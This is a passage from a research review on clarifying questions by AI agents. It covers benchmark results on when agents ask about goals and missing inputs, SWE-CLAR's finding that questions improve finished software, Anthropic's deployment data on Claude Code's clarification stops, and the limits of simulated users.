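| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
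| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas, an agent that learned the goal early did almost as well as one that had known it from the start, but most of the benefit of learning it was gone by 30% of the way through the task. Every later action depends on the goal. Missing input, such as which file to use, affects fewer steps, and the agent can sometimes find it by looking around.

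The results reported by Gulati and colleagues don't support their conclusion that an answer after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The only clear case in their table is on MCP-Atlas, when the answer came 90% of the way through, and on SWE-Bench Pro even the latest answers helped. Each row covers between 18 and 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. The SWE-Bench Pro rows also understate the effect of timing, because some of those tasks took a single action and all five message timings fell at the same moment. On the third benchmark, a simulated company, the agents failed so often that timing hardly mattered.

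An agent does best to look through the files it has been given before asking, since they may contain the answer, but to ask before it builds anything on a guess. In 300 further sessions where the agents were free to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked their first questions on average 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively, which is late for a question about the goal. Newer models have replaced all three.

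### Whether clarification improves the finished software

*SWE-CLAR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how an agent's questions affected the complete programs it wrote. The researchers built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could ask a simulated client any number of questions. It then wrote the software without further help, and a task counted as done only if the software passed every test. The researchers also tested two of the models under two other conditions, one with no client and one with complete requirements.

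| Model | No client | Questions before coding | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

For GPT-5.6 Luna, asking the client questions closed 62% of the gap between results with no client and results with complete requirements. For GLM-5.3 Flash, it closed 52%. This is the strongest evidence that clarification improves results, although the no-client baseline is artificially low. The tests run each program in one fixed way, which the agent may need to learn from the client. Without a client, the agent could write sensible software that fails because the tests can't start it, whereas a human customer would probably ask how to run it.

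Most of the remaining gap seems to come from questions the agents didn't ask. Across the nine models in the study, the agents ended the conversation when the client had fully explained, on average, only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements. They understood most of what they heard. In a separate quiz on the fully explained requirements, they gave wrong answers on 3% to 6% of them and incomplete answers on another 2% to 15%.

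An agent can also understand an answer and still fail to apply it. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly stated that its program should report an error when it received malformed data. But the program it wrote converted one kind of malformed data into a valid empty list and continued without reporting an error.

Li, Wang and colleagues also let the same two models keep asking questions while they wrote the code. Success fell from 49% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash, and both models did worse on the quiz. The researchers suspect that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers as they revised their code. The drop fits Gulati and colleagues' finding that early answers are worth more, but the experiment compared two ways of working, so it doesn't isolate the cause.

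### Questions from deployed agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports data from about 500,000 real user sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. This suggests the agent has some sense of when it is unsure, but Anthropic cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the numbers.

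The agent most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to get diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), to get a password or other access (12%), and to get approval (11%). Only some of these stops concern a gap in the request.

Users' reasons for interrupting an agent hint at what it failed to ask. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of these interruptions must have followed plain mistakes, but others probably supplied facts that the agent could have requested. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users, but they also more often let the agent run without approving each action. Operators who work this way depend on the agent to raise its own doubts because they no longer see each action before it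 happens.

Claude classified the sessions and the reasons, and Anthropic's staff could not read the conversations because of privacy. The data come from one product in late 2025 and early 2026. They also don't measure how much a question helped, since nobody knows how the same session would have gone without it.

### Simulated users

The experiments on asking questions all used simulated or scripted users, who differ from people in ways that affect the results, such as always having an answer. In PersonaCUABench, 78% of the simulated user's answers added details that were not in the task, and 9% contradicted the task. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. A real person can also be wrong about what she wants, but she still decides what the agent should do, whereas an agent in a benchmark loses points for following details the simulated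 user made up.

In SWE-Clar, a second model checked the client's replies before the agent saw them, a check that real clients' replies don't get. The second model sent back the replies to 561 of 4,418 questions for revision. More than half of those replies were wrong, and the revisions corrected most of the wrong ones.

Simulated users also explain themselves better than real users do. Li, Cao and colleagues cite a study in which 451 people took the place of the simulated customers in another benchmark. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people, and gave more complete information at the start. An agent that copes with simulated customers may need to ask real ones more questions, and may get less useful replies.

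Simulated users never tire of questions, so C in the rule is zero and any question that might help is worth asking. SWE-Clar neither limits questions nor deducts points for them, while CONTRA's limit of five and ClarEval's discount for later turns are rough substitutes for C. With a real user, C probably rises with each question. If the first question takes 5 minutes of her time but the sixth interrupts a meeting and takes 15, a question that would save 12 minutes on average is worth asking first but not sixth. She may also start replying "whatever you think" without reading the question, which lets the agent guess but doesn't give it the missing information.

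Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer either. A shop owner who wants a booking system may never have considered what should happen when two customers reserve the same table at the same moment. She can't answer the agent's question until it explains what each option would mean for her customers. Benchmarks that simulate a client with complete requirements don't test whether an agent can give this explanation, because the client never needs it.
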